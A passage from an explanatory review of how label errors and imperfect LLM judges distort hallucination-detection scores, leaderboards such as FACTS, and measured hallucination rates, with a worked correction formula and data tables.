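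But the method favours prompted models. The researchers reviewed a label only if at least one of four prompted models gave a different verdict, so every correction moved a label toward a prompted model's verdict. If all four models made the same mistake as the annotator, the label stayed wrong. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to limit this bias, but the other prompted models used the same instructions and probably give many of the same verdicts. The remaining bias may partly explain MiniCheck-7B's fall.

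The same selection explains the strange scores in the last column. If ambiguous labels were arbitrary, a judge would get a macro-F1 of about 0.5. o1 scored 0.094, so it disagreed with nearly all of them, as expected in a set of labels that similar models had disputed. The column is therefore poor evidence that Llama-3.1-8B handles ambiguity better than o1.

### When a model writes the labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a model's verdicts instead. To measure how this affects test scores, Chen and colleagues scored their detectors on TRIVIA+ against the human labels, labels written by a language model, and two sets of human labels with 15% errors added. The errors in one set are votes by annotators who had disagreed with the majority, and the errors in the other are random.

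| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model's labels | F1, dissenting annotators | F1, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | 0.694 | – | 0.680 | 0.609 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.613 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.611 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge's F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929 when the same verdicts were scored against the model's labels. Those labels came from the zero-shot judge's prompt and were 74.9% accurate, the same as the zero-shot judge. The few-shot judge is that judge with three examples added to the prompt, so its score of 0.929 measures how much the examples change the model's verdicts and gives very little information about how well it detects hallucinations. The zero-shot judge has no score against these labels because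 it would have been compared with its own verdicts.

Scoring the few-shot judge against the model's labels hides about 85% of the judge's errors. The judge was right on 73.8% of the answers and agreed with the model's labels on 93.0%. If the two had made independent errors, they would have agreed on only about 62%. The published accuracies imply that both were wrong on about 22% of the answers, and scoring against the model's labels counts the judge as correct on all of these.

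Labels from a model also distort comparisons between detectors. The five detectors score within 0.031 of each other on human labels, but the few-shot judge leads the trained detector by 0.22 on the model's labels. A team using the model's labels to choose between those two would see a large advantage that doesn't exist.

Even the trained detector's F1 rose, although its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%. The model marked about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% for the human annotators, and a higher share of hallucinated answers makes a high F1 easier to get.

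Random errors lowered every score by 0.04 to 0.09 and moved the trained detector from last place to first, though by a trivial margin. The dissenting votes barely changed the scores or the ranking. Chen and colleagues suspect that annotators disagree mostly about borderline answers, which the detectors often get wrong, so a changed label raises a detector's score about as often as it lowers it. Random errors also fall on easy answers that the detectors had judged correctly.

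Some recent research depends entirely on labels made by models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that false claims become more common toward the end of a long response, and that this increase is steeper in larger models. Claude labelled every claim, usually after searching the web. Chakrabarti did not validate these labels against human ones, and instead supports them with a separate signal based on token probabilities, which predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71.

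If Claude's error rates were the same for every model and every part of a response, they would make the reported increase smaller than the true one. They could create a false trend only if they varied across models or parts of a response. For example, larger models might add more obscure details late in a response, and Claude might fail to find support for the true ones. A few hundred human labels, spread over early and late claims by small and large models, would test whether the error rates vary in this way.

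### Using an imperfect judge to compare generators

Many researchers use a judge to find out which generator hallucinates less. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested how well this works with two prompted GPT models and three trained MiniCheck detectors as judges. They used LLM-AggreFact, split into 14 datasets, where human labels give each generator's hallucination rate.

Judges with nearly equal scores often flagged different claims. GPT-4 Turbo averaged a balanced accuracy of 76.2% and Bespoke-MiniCheck 77.4%, but on five of the 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On ExpertQA, they had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck did roughly the reverse.

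These differences also affect the measured hallucination rates, so the choice of judge could change a developer's view of how serious the problem is. On a set of summaries of media interviews, all five judges had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of hallucinated claims by 12.3 percentage points and one of the MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2. The errors were larger for whole summaries, which fail if they contain a single hallucinated claim. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 18.3 points too low, and the MiniCheck model's was 21.2 points too high.

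The judges' rankings of generators were somewhat more reliable. On eight datasets with at least six generators, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairwise comparisons wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20% wrong. In these cases, the judge either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the human labels showed. No judge reversed a significant difference. This is a fairly weak test because most of the generators were too similar, or had too few labelled claims, for the human labels to separate them.

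A judge can also favour claims worded like the source. The judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when those claims shared much of their wording with the source. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the wording was very different. A generator that copies sentences and changes a detail may therefore score better than one that rephrases accurately.

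Godbole and Jia treat the human labels as correct, and Seo and colleagues later found errors in the same datasets. Label errors may explain some of the misestimates, but they wouldn't explain why judges disagree so much with each other.

### The judges behind the FACTS leaderboard

The FACTS leaderboard, which Google researchers run with the data science platform Kaggle, ranks models on four tests of factual accuracy, all scored by language models. The Grounding test measures faithfulness to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the test's three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge decides whether a whole response is grounded, and the score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Using models from two companies is meant to limit how much judges favour their own output. The judges also disqualify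 responses that avoid the question, because a vague answer can easily be faithful to the document.

The researchers chose the pair with the highest macro-F1 on 320 human-rated responses, 68 of which were ungrounded. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses flagged (of 252) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
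| GPT-5 | New | 46 | 69 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 19 | 18 | 12% |
| GPT-4o (original judge) | Old | 20 | 29 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original judge) | Old | 19 | 54 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original judge) | Old | 10 | 3 | 4% |

The new judges detect far more ungrounded responses than the original ones, but their macro-F1 is only 0.65. With a slightly modified prompt, GPT-5 detected more than twice as many ungrounded responses but raised almost four times as many false alarms.

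The new pair of judges is no better at estimating the overall rate. People rated 21% of these responses as ungrounded. The three original judges would have reported 14% on average, and the new pair 30%.

False alarms also limit how high a model can score. At these error rates, a model would score about 78% if all its responses were grounded and about 42% if none were. The best Grounding score on the leaderboard, 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would then be close to the maximum. But the error rates can't be the same for every model, because OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the 42% minimum, and disqualified responses may explain only part of the gap. The leaderboard's margins of about two points don't include these judging errors.

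Cheng and colleagues also compared human annotators with the judge used for questions about images. The judge flagged 78% of the responses that contradicted the facts, and 63% of its flags were right, so it flagged about a quarter more contradictions than people did. For short factual questions, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which is much easier. They use only Gemini 2.5 Pro for these questions because a panel of models from three companies gave the same rankings. This shows that the models agree, but they may share mistakes.

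### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

Suppose a generator hallucinates in 5% of its responses, and the judge misses 32% of ungrounded responses and wrongly flags 27% of grounded ones, as GPT-5 did with the new FACTS prompt. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are hallucinated, and the judge catches 34 of them. It also flags 260 of the 950 grounded responses. In total, it reports 294 hallucinations, or 29%, almost six times the true rate.

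Let $p$ be the true rate, $q$ the reported rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The reported rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$q=pr+(1-p)f\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With $q=0.294$, $r=0.676$ and $f=0.274$, the numerator is 0.020 and the denominator 0.402, which gives back the true rate of 5%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurate the estimates of $r$ and $f$ are. The 27% comes from 252 responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 33%. The corrected rate would be about 16% at the lower end of that interval, but at the upper end it would be negative, which is impossible. The table repeats the calculation for the two judges that Liu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth, varying only the false-alarm rate within its interval.

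| Judge | Missed | False alarms | Reported when the true rate is 5% | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on FACTS | 32% | 27% | 29% | below 0% to 16% |
| gpt-6-sol on RAGTruth | 6% | 29% | 32% | 1.7% to 7.9% |
| pplx on RAGTruth | 31% | 3% | 6.4% | 3.6% to 6.0% |

Of the three, pplx is by far the best for measuring a low hallucination rate because it raises so few false alarms, although it misses almost a third of the hallucinations. The ranges for gpt-6-sol and pplx are narrower partly because their false-alarm rates come from 1,732 supported answers instead of 252. Only adding human labels, not judging more new responses, would narrow these ranges.

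The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on every generator's claims, but Godbole and Jia's results show that this is not always true. They estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on one generator's labelled claims, then used them to correct the estimated hallucination rates for the other five generators in RAGTruth. They also tried moving the judge's cut-off until the estimated rate for the first generator matched the rate from human labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

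| RAGTruth task | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| News summaries (recent news) | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula improved the estimates on questions but worsened them on the other three tasks. It did especially badly when the first generator was GPT-3.5, and its average error in that case was 66 points on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. GPT-3.5 hallucinated least, and it made so few unsupported claims that the estimate of recall was unreliable. If the estimated recall is close to the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by almost zero. For this reason, Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best generator.

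Adjusting the cut-off reduced the error on all four tasks, but it requires a judge that returns a score. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every task, so the best cut-off for sorting individual claims isn't necessarily the best one for counting them.

Developers now publish error rates low enough for grader mistakes to matter. In an OpenAI chart of ChatGPT's answers to real users with browsing enabled, 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.9% from the older GPT-4o. The grader behind the 4.5% figure can't have wrongly flagged much more than 5% of the correct claims, because those false alarms alone would have exceeded the total. But the figure doesn't limit the share of errors the grader could have missed. If it missed half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 9%. If it caught 90% of errors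 and wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims, the true rates would be about 2.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.4% for GPT-4o, a larger improvement than the chart shows.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its estimates of how often the model produces disallowed content. Some of these estimates are below one in a thousand, and the card warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise, "especially for low prevalence behaviors". It compares the new model with its predecessor using the same process, which is safer than quoting either rate alone as long as the labeller makes errors equally often on both models' outputs.
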